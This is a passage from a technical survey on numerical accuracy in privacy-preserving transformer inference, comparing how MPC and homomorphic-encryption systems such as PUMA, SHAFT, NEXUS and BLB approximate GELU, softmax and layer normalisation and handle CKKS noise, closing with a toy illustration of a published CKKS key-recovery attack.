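GELU(x), which equals x·Φ(x), is almost zero for very negative inputs and almost x for large ones. For example, GELU(−4) is −0.0001 and GELU(4) is 3.9999. Only the curved section in between needs more computation, so most transformer protocols use comparisons to find where an input lies and apply a simple formula to that section.

PUMA, by Dong and colleagues, approximates GELU as 0 below −4, a cubic polynomial from −4 to −1.95, a polynomial of degree six from −1.95 to 3, and x above 3. They fitted the polynomials by least squares and report a maximum error of 0.014, a mean of 0.0017 and a median of 0.00004. The median is so small because more than half of the test points must have been on the nearly flat or nearly straight parts of the curve. Errors on the bend are much larger. At x = 0, where GELU is exactly 0, the published polynomial gives 0.0085. At x = 3 it gives 3.016 instead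 of 2.996. This error of 0.020 exceeds the reported maximum, and test points that stopped just short of 3 would miss it.

Other systems use the fact that GELU(x) equals x/2 plus a term that is the same for x and −x, which lets a protocol compute that term from |x|. BOLT approximates this term with a degree-four polynomial for |x| up to 2.7, which takes two secure multiplications. SecFormer (2024) approximates the error function inside GELU with a Fourier series, a weighted sum of sine waves, and then multiplies by x/2.

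Sine waves suit secret sharing because of the angle-addition formula. The servers hold shares of sin r and cos r for a random r, and reveal d = x − r. Since sin x = sin d · cos r + cos d · sin r and d is public, each server can compute its share of sin x without a secure multiplication.

*SHAFT* (Kei and Chow, 2025), a two-server system for transformers, applies the series to a more convenient function, the difference between GELU and ReLU. This correction equals −u·(1 − Φ(u)), where u is the absolute value of x. It looks like a sine wave near zero and approaches zero for large u. The protocol approximates it with eight sine terms for u below 4 and sets it to zero beyond that. For x = 1, the eight terms add up to −0.1570, while the exact correction is −0.1587, so the approximated GELU is 0.8430 instead of 0.8413. For x = −1, ReLU is 0, so the approximated GELU is the correction alone, −0.1570.

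Kei and Chow compared the three designs on inputs between −5 and 5.

| System | Formula on the bend | Flat or straight beyond | Maximum error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecFormer | sine series for the error function, times x/2 | ±2.40 | 0.0194 | 0.0050 |
| BOLT | polynomial of degree four | ±2.7 | 0.0094 | 0.0012 |
| SHAFT | ReLU plus eight sine terms | ±4 | 0.0046 | 0.0007 |

In SecFormer and BOLT, the largest error occurs where the protocol starts replacing GELU(x) with x. This replacement causes an error of x·(1 − Φ(x)), which is 0.0195 at 2.40 and 0.0094 at 2.7. These values almost equal the two systems' maximum errors, so approximating the curved part more accurately would not lower either maximum. SHAFT makes this replacement from 4 onwards, where the error is only 0.0001, and its largest error comes from its series approximation.

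Kei and Chow posted a revised version in December 2025 that corrects some evaluation numbers but leaves the conclusions unchanged. The error figure for GELU can be checked from the published coefficients, which give a maximum error of about 0.0045 near x = 0.13. The same method works for SiLU, the activation function in the LLaMA models, with a maximum error of 0.0054 using 12 sine terms on inputs between −8 and 8.

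### Measuring function error in ULPs

Kei and Chow also state their errors in units in the last place (ULPs), the gaps between neighbouring representable numbers. With 12 fractional bits, one ULP is 1/4,096, and SHAFT's GELU is off by at most 19 ULPs and by 3 on average, compared with 39 and 5 for BOLT's. SHAFT's maximum error is equivalent to about 300 ULPs at the 16 fractional bits it runs with and about 1,200 at PUMA's 18, so errors in ULPs are hard to interpret without the number of fractional bits.

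ULP error comes from floating-point math libraries. Rathee, Rathee and colleagues (2021) argue in *SIRNN*, a library of secure math functions from Microsoft Research, that it is a better measure than absolute or relative error. Absolute error can be small even when a function returns twice the correct value, if that value is tiny. Relative error catches this case but is undefined when the exact result is zero. ULP error counts the representable numbers between the exact result and the computed one, so it is always defined. Intel's SVML library has an error below 4 ULPs, and its MKL library guarantees an error below 1 ULP.

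This argument is weaker for fixed-point numbers. They are evenly spaced, so the ULP error is the absolute error multiplied by 2^f. With 12 fractional bits, returning 0.0002 instead of 0.0001 is an error of 0.4 ULPs, although the result is twice the correct value. However, ULP error is still useful for judging whether a better formula would help. An error of 3 ULPs is close to the limit of the number format, whereas an error of 1,000 ULPs comes almost entirely from the formula.

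Early systems often replaced the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), with three straight pieces: 0 below −0.5, x + 0.5 in the middle and 1 above 0.5. At x = 0.5 the sigmoid is 0.622 and the replacement is 1, an error of 0.378, or about 1,547 ULPs with 12 fractional bits. When Rathee and colleagues tested this replacement, it reduced a network's accuracy from 84.4 to 60.95 per cent.

### Softmax

Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Large exponentials overflow fixed-point formats. In PUMA's format, a product must stay below about 134 million before truncation, and e^19 is about 178 million. Most protocols therefore first subtract the largest score from every score. This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The exponentials then lie between 0 and 1, and the sum of n of them lies between 1 and n.

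For example, the scores 5, 4 and 1 become 0, −1 and −4. Their exponentials are 1, 0.3679 and 0.0183, which add up to 1.3862, so the weights are 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013.

Dong and colleagues compute the exponential as (1 + x/2^t)^(2^t), which approaches e^x as t grows. The protocol divides x by 2^t, adds 1 and squares the result t times. With t = 5, which they chose by experiment, the formula is (1 + x/32)^32. This gives 0.3621 for x = −1, which is 1.6 per cent below e^−1, and 0.0139 for x = −4, which is 24 per cent below e^−4. The relative error is roughly x²/64, so it grows quickly as scores fall further below the maximum.

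After normalisation, the approximated weights are 0.727, 0.263 and 0.010. The smallest is still 23 per cent too low, but the difference is only 0.003. Each weight scales a row of V, so its absolute error determines the effect on the output. The absolute error of the exponential is largest near x = −2, where it is about 0.0085. Below that, it falls because the exponential shrinks faster than the relative error grows.

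However, the errors do not cancel, because the formula always gives a value below e^x for negative x. The approximation is equivalent to an exact softmax with each score x replaced by about x − x²/64. A score of −4 becomes −4.27 and a score of −6 becomes −6.64, while the top score stays at 0, so the top token always gains weight. Suppose that one token has the top score and 500 others score 6 lower. The exact softmax gives the top token 45 per cent of the weight, and the approximation gives it 61 per cent. Each of the other weights is off by less than 0.0004, but together these errors shift about a sixth of the total weight to the top token.

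Each extra squaring raises t by one and roughly halves this error, but doubles the relative rounding error. An error of one unit in x/2^t becomes a relative error of about 2^t/2^18 in the final result, which is 0.01 per cent for t = 5, 0.1 per cent for t = 8 and 1.6 per cent for t = 12. SHAFT uses t = 8 where it needs an exponential.

The formula also needs a cut-off. Dong and colleagues return 0 for inputs below −14, because e^−14 is smaller than the smallest positive number in their format. Without the cut-off, an input of −64 would give (1 − 2)^32 = 1, the same result as for the top score. Such inputs are common in language models, which hide later tokens from earlier ones by adding a very large negative number to the later tokens' scores.

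For the final division, Dong and colleagues compute one reciprocal of the sum and multiply each exponential by it, instead of performing n divisions. A common way to compute the reciprocal of s is Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess y with 2y − s·y². Each step squares the relative error. For s = 1.386 and a first guess of 0.5, the relative error falls from 31 per cent to 9 per cent, 0.9 per cent and 0.008 per cent in three steps. For s = 5, the same first guess is 150 per cent too high, so the error grows at every step. The first guess must therefore suit every possible sum, which for 128 tokens can be anywhere from 1 to 128.

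### Softmax as a differential equation

Finding the largest score takes many rounds of communication. Kei and Chow count 116 rounds for a softmax over 128 scores in CrypTen, the framework of Knott and colleagues. Kei and Chow's protocol needs 41 because it avoids computing the maximum, the exponential and the reciprocal.

The protocol builds on a method that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, which multiplies all the scores by a number s that rises from 0 to 1. At s = 0 all tokens have equal weights, and at s = 1 the weights are the softmax of the original scores. In between, each weight y changes at the rate y·(x − m), where x is the token's score and m is the current weighted average of the scores. The protocol follows this curve in t steps, multiplying every weight by 1 + (x − m)/t in each step.

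The weights add up to 1 after every step. They also stay non-negative if the largest and smallest scores differ by at most the number of steps t, because x − m is then never below −t. If the scores are further apart, a weight can become negative and the result can be badly wrong. Keeping the weights non-negative in transformers would require 128 or 256 steps, with two multiplication rounds per step. Kei and Chow use 16 steps and clip all scores to the range from −4 to 12.

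The table applies the methods to the scores 5, 4 and 1. The last column shows a much cruder method from MPCFormer, a 2023 system, which replaces the exponential with (x + c)². Here c is 5.

| Score | Exact weight | PUMA's formula, t = 5 | SHAFT's 16 steps | Squares instead of exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.721 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 0.265 | 0.263 | 0.270 | 0.373 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.166 |

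SHAFT's method is about as accurate as PUMA's for scores between −4 and 12. Outside this range, the error can be much larger because the protocol moves each score to the nearest limit. Two tokens with scores of 13 and 15 should have weights of 0.12 and 0.88, but both scores become 12 and the weights become equal. Scores of −3 and −8 should give weights of 0.993 and 0.007, but −8 becomes −4 and the weights become about 0.73 and 0.27. A very negative score used to mask a token would also become −4 unless the system handles masked tokens separately.

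Adding the same number to all scores does not change the exact softmax, but it can change SHAFT's result. Kei and Chow justify their range by arguing that a word usually relates closely to only a few others, so most scores are small. They placed most of the range above zero because large scores dominate the sum. This is plausible for the models they tested, but they publish error figures only for GELU and SiLU, and for softmax they rely on the accuracy of whole models.

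### Layer normalisation

For layer normalisation, protocols perform only one difficult operation per vector, the inverse square root of the variance, and multiply each entry's deviation from the mean by the result. *Iron* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2022), a two-party system, saves a further multiplication because the server knows both the scale factor γ and the weights of the next matrix product, and can multiply them together in advance.

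The usual method for the inverse square root is again Newton's iteration, which replaces a guess y with y·(3 − v·y²)/2, where v is the variance. For v = 2 and a first guess of 1, the next guesses are 0.5, 0.625, 0.6934, 0.7067 and 0.7071, the last correct to six digits. For v = 4, the same first guess gives −0.5, which has the right size but the wrong sign. For v = 10, the guesses grow without limit. The iteration reaches the correct value only if v·y² is below 3 at the start.

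The range of the variance is therefore the main difficulty. Softmax inputs have an upper limit once the protocol subtracts the maximum, but the layer normalisation formula does not limit the variance of a vector inside a transformer. SHAFT computes an initial guess from v using an exponential, then performs five iterations. Together these steps take 18 rounds, and layer normalisation accounts for 43 to 45 per cent of SHAFT's rounds.

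The layer normalisation formulas in Dong and colleagues' PUMA paper and in Hao and colleagues' paper compute the variance by summing the squared deviations without dividing by the length of the vector. For BERT's vectors of 768 numbers, this would make the normalised entries almost 28 times too small. PUMA's benchmark scores are so close to the floating-point scores that its code must include the division.

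Rathee and colleagues take a more robust approach, first using the highest non-zero bit of the input to shift it to between 1 and 2. For example, 200 is 1.5625 · 2^7. The inverse square root of 1.5625 is 0.8, that of 2^7 is 0.0884, and their product is 0.0707, which is the inverse square root of 200. The difficult computation then only involves numbers between 1 and 2, where one method of choosing the starting guess works for all inputs.

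### Lookup tables and proved bounds

Rathee and colleagues use a lookup table for that starting guess and refine it with a few steps of Goldschmidt's method, a relative of Newton's. They compute the exponential from tables without iterative refinement. The protocol splits the bits of a negative input into short digits, looks up the exponential of each digit and multiplies the results, since e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b. A 16-bit input therefore needs two tables of 256 entries instead of one table of 65,536.

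The error of this exponential is at most 3 ULPs. Such a bound can be proved by exhaustive testing when inputs are short. A 16-bit input has only 65,536 possible values, so a program can compare the function with a high-precision reference on all of them and find the true maximum error. This is a much stronger result than the maximum over a grid, as PUMA's error at x = 3 shows. Exhaustive testing is still practical for 32-bit inputs but not for 64-bit ones, and it works only for functions of one number. A softmax over 128 scores has far too many possible inputs, so a bound for the whole function has to combine the bounds for its exponential, sum and reciprocal.

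*LLAMA*, a 2022 library unrelated to the language models of that name, also offers provably precise math functions. It uses function secret sharing, in which each server holds a key for a hidden function instead of a share of a number. Its communication is at least ten times lower than SIRNN's.

*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is a three-server system that also protects against a server that deviates from the protocol. It uses lookup tables for reciprocals and inverse square roots. A direct table for a 32-bit input would need 4.3 billion entries, so it scales the input into the interval from 1/b to 1, for a chosen base b. With b = 2 and 12 fractional bits, the table needs 2,048 entries.

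Some error remains in the method of Cheng and colleagues, which they describe as preserving the exact semantics of the functions. Each table entry is correctly rounded, but scaling also rounds the input to 12 fractional bits. Near 0.5, the reciprocal changes four times as fast as its input, so an input error of one unit can shift the result by about four units.

Tables, polynomials and iterations have different limitations. A polynomial's error depends on its degree and breakpoints, and extra precision in the ring does not remove it. High powers can also overflow. An iteration can be as accurate as the format allows, but it needs a suitable starting point and many rounds. A table has almost no approximation error, but it is practical only for short inputs.

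Greater accuracy also takes more communication. In *Iron*, Hao and colleagues build their functions from SIRNN's precise components and compute GELU through the hyperbolic tangent, using a formula that itself differs from x·Φ(x) by up to about 0.0005. In *Nimbus*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that one transformer block of BERT takes 689 megabytes for softmax and 284 for GELU with Iron's method, compared with 354 and 185 with the polynomials of BumbleBee, a more recent two-party system.

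### Fitting the function to typical inputs

Nimbus, a two-party system, reduces these figures to 115 and 53 megabytes by allowing large errors on rare inputs. Li and colleagues observed that in BERT's fourth block, GELU inputs cluster around −3 and fewer than 10 per cent are above zero. They therefore chose polynomials that minimise squared error weighted by how often each input occurs, estimating these frequencies from 512 tokens of training text.

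Li and colleagues approximate GELU as 0 below about −2.1, a quadratic polynomial from there to about 0.2, and x above that. The breakpoints vary slightly from layer to layer. Near x = 0.75 the approximation is off by 0.17, more than eight times the largest error in PUMA's GELU. On test data, they measured an overall error of only about 0.005 (as an L2 norm), close to that of BumbleBee's more precise polynomials. This low error depends on the test data resembling the training text. Inputs in another language or from another field could fall more often where the fit is poor.

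Low-degree polynomials also allow a smaller ring. In a 32-bit ring with 12 fractional bits, Nimbus's error remained steady, while BumbleBee's GELU overflowed with more than 10 fractional bits. The overflow occurs because BumbleBee's polynomial contains x^6, which is 729 at x = 3 and needs 10 integer bits. Right after a multiplication, 11 integer bits are available with 10 fractional bits, but only 9 with 11 fractional bits.

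Without further training, Nimbus lost about 0.6 percentage points on average over eight language tasks. After Li and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model with the new functions in place, the loss fell to 0.08 points.

### Replacing the functions and retraining

MPCFormer uses replacements that are not meant to stay close to the original functions. It replaces GELU with x²/8 + x/4 + 1/2, which equals 0.5 at x = 0, where GELU is 0, and 1.5 at x = −4, where GELU is almost 0. According to Kei and Chow, such replacements reduce accuracy by more than 5 per cent. Designers try to recover the loss by knowledge distillation, which trains the altered network to imitate the outputs of the original.

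Layer normalisation is especially sensitive to changes. MPCFormer estimated its running time with batch normalisation, which uses fixed averages from training instead of each vector's own mean and variance. Dong and colleagues made the same change to an unencrypted BERT without retraining it, and its Matthews correlation on a grammar task fell from 0.616 to −0.020, which is no better than guessing.

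Cheng and colleagues list 15 secure systems for transformers and mark six of them, including BOLT, MPCFormer and SecFormer, as needing fine-tuning or retraining. Dong and colleagues object that some users have too little data for retraining and that retraining may not restore performance. Cheng and colleagues also note that retraining requires unencrypted data, which is often unrealistic where privacy matters.

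Retraining changes a network's weights as well as its functions, so encrypted outputs that closely match the retrained network's floating-point outputs may still differ from the original's. The same applies to the drug-screening network that replaced DeepDTAGen. Two of the fine-tuned Nimbus models scored slightly higher than the originals, which shows that a network can equal or exceed the original's accuracy without giving the same answers. The hospital with the chest X-rays would have to repeat any clinical testing of the original network on the retrained one.

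A careful evaluation of such a system therefore needs two comparisons. Comparing the secure run with the retrained floating-point model measures numerical error, and comparing the retrained model with the original measures the effect of the redesign.

### The function in the security proof

Papers that approximate functions usually also prove their protocols secure by comparing them with an imaginary trusted party, as in the proofs for truncation. The guarantee depends on which function the trusted party computes.

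Kei and Chow's list of these ideal functions includes softmax and GELU under their usual names, but according to a footnote, the trusted party computes the approximated versions, with the same clipping, steps and sine terms as the protocol. The protocol's output therefore matches the ideal output by definition. The same proof would work if the sine series had two terms instead of eight, or if its coefficients were wrong.

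Having the trusted party compute the approximated function is reasonable for privacy. If it computed the exact GELU instead, the approximated output would differ from the exact one in a way that depends on the input, and the proof would have to show that this difference reveals nothing. But a security theorem about the approximated function does not establish that the output is close to the floating-point model's.

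Rathee and colleagues treat the two questions separately in SIRNN. They write each math function as an ordinary fixed-point program, prove a bound on its error relative to the exact function, and design a protocol that reproduces the program's output. The bound therefore also applies to the secure function. Most secure systems for transformers have no such bound.

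## Noise in homomorphic encryption

Under homomorphic encryption, the server can only add, multiply and rearrange encrypted numbers. In the CKKS scheme, some of the noise that protects each ciphertext remains in the decrypted results, where it acts like a rounding error.

### Scale and bits of precision

A CKKS ciphertext holds a whole vector. The client encodes N/2 real numbers, called slots, as a polynomial with N coefficients, using a transform related to the Fourier transform. During this step, it multiplies the numbers by a scale Δ and rounds the coefficients to integers. One addition or multiplication of ciphertexts acts on all slots at once. Zhang, Yang and colleagues present NEXUS in *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive*. The client sends one encrypted input and receives one encrypted answer. NEXUS uses 32,768 slots and a scale of about 2^50. CKKS is closer to a fixed-point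 format because all slots share one scale, although the paper describes it as supporting floating-point numbers.

The ciphertext is a pair (c₀, c₁). The owner of the secret key s computes c₀ + c₁·s modulo a large number, which gives Δ·m + e, where Δ is the scaling factor, m is the message and e is the noise. Dividing by Δ gives m + e/Δ. The number of correct bits after the binary point is therefore about log₂Δ − log₂|e|.

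For example, at a scale of 2^20, or 1,048,576, a slot with the value 2.7 has a scaled value of 2,831,155. If the noise adds 40, the client decrypts 2,831,195 and divides by the scale to get 2.700038. The error is 0.000038, or about 2^−14.7, so the result has 14.7 bits of precision. The noise takes up the other 5.3 of the scale's 20 bits, because log₂ 40 is about 5.3.

Multiplying two ciphertexts that contain Δx + e₁ and Δy + e₂ gives Δ²·xy + Δ·(x·e₂ + y·e₁) + e₁·e₂, which has scale Δ², like an untruncated fixed-point product. The server restores the scale by rescaling, which divides the ciphertext by a prime close to Δ. Rescaling does the same job as truncation on shares, but it needs no messages and adds only a small rounding error. The remaining noise is mainly x·e₂ + y·e₁, so each value multiplies the noise of the other. With x = 2.7, y = 0.1 and noise of 40 in both, the new noise is 112.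 The client would decrypt about 0.270107 instead of 0.27, which is 13.2 bits of precision.

Zhang and colleagues list an error bound for each basic operation in NEXUS. The table converts these bounds into bits and into units of PUMA's fixed-point format, which has 18 fractional bits.

| Operation | Error bound | Bits of precision | Units at 18 fractional bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and encryption | 6.73 × 10⁻⁸ | 23.8 | 0.018 |
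| Rescaling | 7.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 27.1 | 0.002 |
| Key switching | 3.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 24.8 | 0.009 |
| Bootstrapping | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 14.5 | 11.3 |

Key switching follows every multiplication of two ciphertexts and every rotation of the slots, so that the original key can again decrypt the result. The errors from key switching, encryption and rescaling are far below the fixed-point rounding error, but the error from bootstrapping is not.

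### Levels and bootstrapping

Rescaling shrinks the modulus as well as the scale. The modulus is a product of primes, and each rescaling removes one of them, so a ciphertext supports only a limited number of successive multiplications, called its levels. NEXUS has 35 levels and a modulus of 1,763 bits. A scale of 2^40 would allow about eight more levels in the same modulus but lose ten bits of precision. A larger modulus would weaken the encryption unless the polynomials were also longer, and longer polynomials slow down every operation.

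Transformers use up levels quickly. One BERT block in NEXUS takes 68 levels: 16 for softmax, 16 for each of two layer normalisations, 14 for GELU and 6 for matrix products. Designers therefore try to save levels. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another non-interactive system, saves one by folding a division inside attention into the model's weights.

When the levels run out, the server must refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping. It first reinterprets the ciphertext modulo the original large modulus. This restores the levels, but the ciphertext now decrypts to the message plus an unknown multiple of q₀, the last remaining prime. The server must remove that multiple without decrypting. Reduction modulo q₀ would do this, but it is not a polynomial, so the server replaces it with a sine wave of period q₀, which is almost a straight line near zero, and approximates the sine with a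 polynomial.

Approximating modular reduction with a polynomial fitted to a sine adds two errors, one from the polynomial and one from the curvature of the sine. With NEXUS's 60-bit q₀ and 50-bit scale, one period of the sine spans 1,024 after decoding. A plain sine would turn a coefficient of 1 into 0.999994 and a coefficient of 10 into 9.9937, so the error grows with the cube of the value. More elaborate methods correct the curvature with a second polynomial. Zhang and colleagues report that a lower-degree polynomial makes bootstrapping faster but much less accurate.

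In NEXUS, bootstrapping takes 14 of the 35 levels and 62 per cent of the running time on ordinary processors. Each block needs four bootstrapping rounds, so a 12-block BERT needs 48. The sine polynomial limits the precision to 14.5 bits, so raising the scale does not help much. If the errors from the 48 rounds added up without being magnified in between, the total could reach 0.002.

### Exact schemes

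BFV and BGV are exact schemes because they keep the noise apart from the message. In BFV, the message is an integer, and decryption rounds to the nearest multiple of the scale. With a scale of 64, the message 5 becomes 320. If the noise is 20, the client gets 340, and 340/64 is about 5.3, which rounds to 5. If the noise is 40, the client gets 360, which wrongly rounds to 6. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (Yang, Liu and Yao, 2026) presents matrix products that work with both exact and approximate schemes, but their outputs are exact only with BFV and BGV.

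BFV is exact only on integers, so the client must still convert real numbers to fixed-point, and the encoding error remains. BFV also has no efficient equivalent of rescaling for the message, so the number of fractional bits grows as it does on shares without truncation, for example from 13 for x to 104 for x⁸. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared BFV and CKKS on five chains of operations from a transformer block. BFV needed a modulus of up to 1,400 bits, for a chain that needed 400 bits in CKKS. On the three chains that the software library used could run in both schemes, BFV sent 1.8 to 2.7 times as much data as CKKS.

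### Converting between ciphertexts and shares

Xu and colleagues' own system, BLB, uses CKKS for chains of additions and multiplications, and secret sharing for comparisons, reciprocals and inverse square roots. It needs no bootstrapping, because re-encrypting the shares gives a fresh ciphertext. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, make the same choice, arguing that transformers tolerate small errors because they already run in finite precision. They also put two real numbers into each slot, as the real and imaginary parts of a complex number, which halves the data sent during conversion.

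Xu and colleagues chose BLB's parameters with a compiler set to keep the mean squared error of each chain below 10⁻¹¹. This gave scales of 38 to 46 bits and root-mean-square errors of 0.26 to 1.8 millionths, or 19 to 22 bits of precision. The shares used afterwards have only 13 fractional bits, so their smallest step is about 120 millionths, at least 66 times the CKKS error. In this design, the number format of the shares limits precision much more than the encryption does.

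To convert a ciphertext into shares, the server adds a random mask and the client decrypts the masked result, so each holds a share of the polynomial's coefficients. Because decoding is linear, each can decode its own share. Decoding also requires truncation, which BLB does locally after extending the ring by 40 bits, so each truncation has a chance below 2^−40 of a wrap error. With a million truncations per inference, this would produce at most about one wrap error in a million inferences.

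The mask has to hide the coefficients. An earlier system, MP2ML, drew uniformly random numbers and then encoded them. Xu and colleagues found that encoding these numbers produces coefficients concentrated near zero. For polynomials with 8,192 coefficients, most of the mask lies in a band covering about 1/360 of the possible range, which can expose the high bits of the result. BLB instead draws the mask's coefficients directly at random.

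### Values outside the fitted interval

CKKS can compute only polynomials, so designers approximate other functions with polynomials fitted on a chosen interval. Outside that interval, the highest power dominates and the result can grow without limit. Comparisons carry the same risk because the server must approximate the sign function (−1 for negative numbers, 1 for positive ones) with polynomials.

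A simple example is the formula (3x − x³)/2, which pushes values between −1 and 1 towards the nearer endpoint. Applying it repeatedly approximates the sign function.

| Input | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.869 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2.5 | −4.06 | 27.4 | −10,278 | 540 billion |

The input 0.5 reaches the correct answer, but 0.01 is so close to zero that it would need several more repetitions. The input 2 gives the wrong sign, and 2.5 gives a meaningless number. NEXUS uses four nested polynomials of degree 9, which separate positive from negative inputs down to magnitudes of about a millionth. These polynomials also require inputs between −1 and 1, so Zhang and colleagues first divide each input by the largest magnitude they expect.

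A very large value in one slot can make a coefficient exceed the modulus and wrap around. Decoding then spreads the error over the whole vector, so a single value can ruin all 32,768 slots, whereas a wrap error on shares initially affects only one number.

Even a value inside the expected range can cause errors. To compute GELU, NEXUS evaluates every piece of its formula for every input and multiplies each piece by a selector that should be 0 or 1. NEXUS follows PUMA's polynomial for the middle piece, which gives 346 at x = 8, although GELU(8) is 8. If the selector for this piece is 0.000001 instead of 0, an error of 0.0003 remains. At x = 20 the polynomial gives about 110,000, and the same selector leaves an error of 0.11. With secret sharing, comparisons are exact, so the selector is exactly 0.

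Zhang and colleagues checked that all GELU inputs in their experiments lay between −8 and 8. For softmax, they subtract a constant instead of the largest score, which avoids the comparisons needed to find it. They approximate the exponential by (1 + x/256)^256 and do not cut off very negative inputs, so a score of −600, which a model might use to hide a token, would give about 7·10³² instead of 0. BLB runs comparisons on secret shares and returns 0 for inputs below −13.

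A designer can widen the interval in case later inputs fall outside the observed range, but a wider interval needs a higher-degree polynomial, which uses more levels.

### Measured function errors

Zhang and colleagues measured the average error of NEXUS's functions on 1,000 evenly distributed random inputs. For the two-party systems, they used published figures, some of them converted from ULPs, so the inputs were not the same for all systems.

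| Function | Iron | BOLT | BumbleBee | NEXUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.00058 | 0.00098 | 0.0011 | 0.00077 |
| Softmax | 0.000032 | 0.0000014 | 0.0000072 | 0.000031 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.0017 | not reported | not reported | 0.00045 |

The NEXUS paper argues that NEXUS is more accurate than systems based on secret sharing. It says that fixed-point numbers with 12 fractional bits are off by about 0.00024, while CKKS adds an error of only 0.0000012 to GELU. The measurements only partly support this argument. Iron has a smaller error than NEXUS on GELU, and BOLT's softmax error is less than one-twentieth of NEXUS's.

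The estimate for CKKS is also too low. It treats the four nested polynomials that approximate the sign function as one polynomial of degree 36, the sum of their degrees. Nesting multiplies degrees, so the correct degree is 9⁴, or 6,561. With that degree, the same rule gives an error of up to about 0.0009 in the sign function. The real error is usually much smaller because the polynomials are nearly flat around −1 and 1, which suppresses noise there, but the published estimate is still not a bound. The polynomial fit is probably the main source of the measured GELU error, since PUMA's polynomials have an average error of 0.0017 even without encryption.

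Xu and colleagues ran NEXUS's published code and found a maximum relative error of 297 per cent in its non-linear functions. They do not state which function or input produced it, so it is unclear whether the error was harmful. An error of 300 per cent is harmless if a GELU value of −0.0001 is returned as −0.0004, but it would change what the model attends to if a softmax weight of 0.2 were returned as 0.8.

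MOAI (Zhang et al.) argues that NEXUS's parts cannot run in sequence as described because they arrange numbers in ciphertexts in incompatible ways, and that NEXUS's reported speed is a sum of separate measurements. NEXUS's function errors also come from separate tests and do not include the noise a value would carry from earlier layers.

### Encrypted text generation

Small errors matter more when a model generates text, because each output token becomes part of the next input. Normally the model picks a token and looks up its embedding, the vector that represents it. Under CKKS the chosen token stays encrypted, so the server cannot look up its embedding. Instead, the server has to compute a vector with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token, then multiply it by the matrix of all embeddings. If the vector is only approximately right, the result is a blend of several embeddings.

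*Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (Rho, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that draws a random number r between 0 and 1, adds up the token probabilities in order, and chooses the token at which the running total passes r. It finds this point by applying an approximate step function to each running total minus r. If r falls almost exactly on the boundary between two tokens, the step function returns about 0.5 and both tokens get about half the weight. Neighbouring tokens in a vocabulary are usually unrelated. In Llama 2, for example, "connection" comes directly before "Active".

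It can be proved that no polynomial gives an exact result for every r. The theorem gives little information about the size of the error, which shrinks as the degree grows, but it explains why some boundary cases always remain. Longer texts are more likely to contain one. If one token in 10,000 were badly blended, 14 per cent of texts with 1,500 tokens would contain at least one. The client does not notice immediately, because it decrypts the vector and takes the largest entry, which gives a single clean token, while the model continues from the blend.

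Rho and colleagues tested two remedies. The first applies the polynomial 3x² − 2x³ to every entry, which pushes values towards 0 or 1. In one case it raised the largest weight from 0.929 to 0.986 and lowered the second largest from 0.041 to 0.005. It cannot resolve an even split because it maps 0.5 to 0.5. The second reorders the vocabulary so that neighbouring tokens have similar embeddings and a blend of two neighbours lies close to both. Finding the best order is a travelling salesman problem, with tokens as cities and dissimilarity as distance. The researchers approximated the solution by always moving to the nearest unvisited token, which raised the average cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) between neighbours from 0.024 to 0.271.

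In the test, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters generated 1,500-token responses to the prompt "Please introduce yourself". Rho and colleagues counted a response as corrupted if it broke down into repeating the token "MS". They also fine-tuned the model on a specific domain for up to 100 steps. The table gives the percentage of corrupted responses, averaged over three runs.

| Fine-tuning steps | Sampler alone | With polynomial | With reordering | With both | Ordinary sampling |
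|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The two remedies together more than halved the failures, but one text in twelve still collapsed without fine-tuning. GPT-4 also rated each text's incoherence from 0 to 4. Without fine-tuning, both remedies together lowered the average score from 1.54 to 0.90, compared with 0.64 for ordinary sampling.

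Fine-tuning had a larger effect than either remedy. After 60 steps, the sampler alone failed in fewer than 1 per cent of texts. The training and evaluation losses were close to zero by then, so the model put nearly all the probability on one token at most positions, and the random number rarely fell near a boundary that could affect the output. A general-purpose assistant's probabilities would not be so concentrated.

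Rho and colleagues ran these experiments without encryption because of the computing time required, but they expect encrypted runs to behave similarly. The results include the error of the approximate step function but not CKKS noise or bootstrapping error. A hybrid system can avoid the approximation error by choosing the token on secret shares, where comparisons are exact.

### When noise reveals the key

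In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that anyone who sees a CKKS ciphertext and its decrypted result may be able to compute the secret key. Existing security proofs had assumed that an attacker never sees decrypted results.

The attack needs only linear algebra. Suppose that all arithmetic is modulo 101, the key is 7 and the ciphertext is (34, 30). Decryption gives 34 + 30·7 = 244, which is 42 modulo 101, the sum of a scaled message of 40 and noise of 2. An observer who knows 34, 30 and 42 can solve 30·s = 8 modulo 101 to find s = 7. If decryption had removed the noise and released only 40, the observer would know only that 30·s equals 6 plus unknown noise. Noise of 0, 1 or 2 would give a key of 81, 44 or 7, respectively. A real key has tens of thousands of coefficients, each with its own unknown noise, so guessing is infeasible. Li and Micciancio used this attack to recover keys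 from the main open-source libraries.

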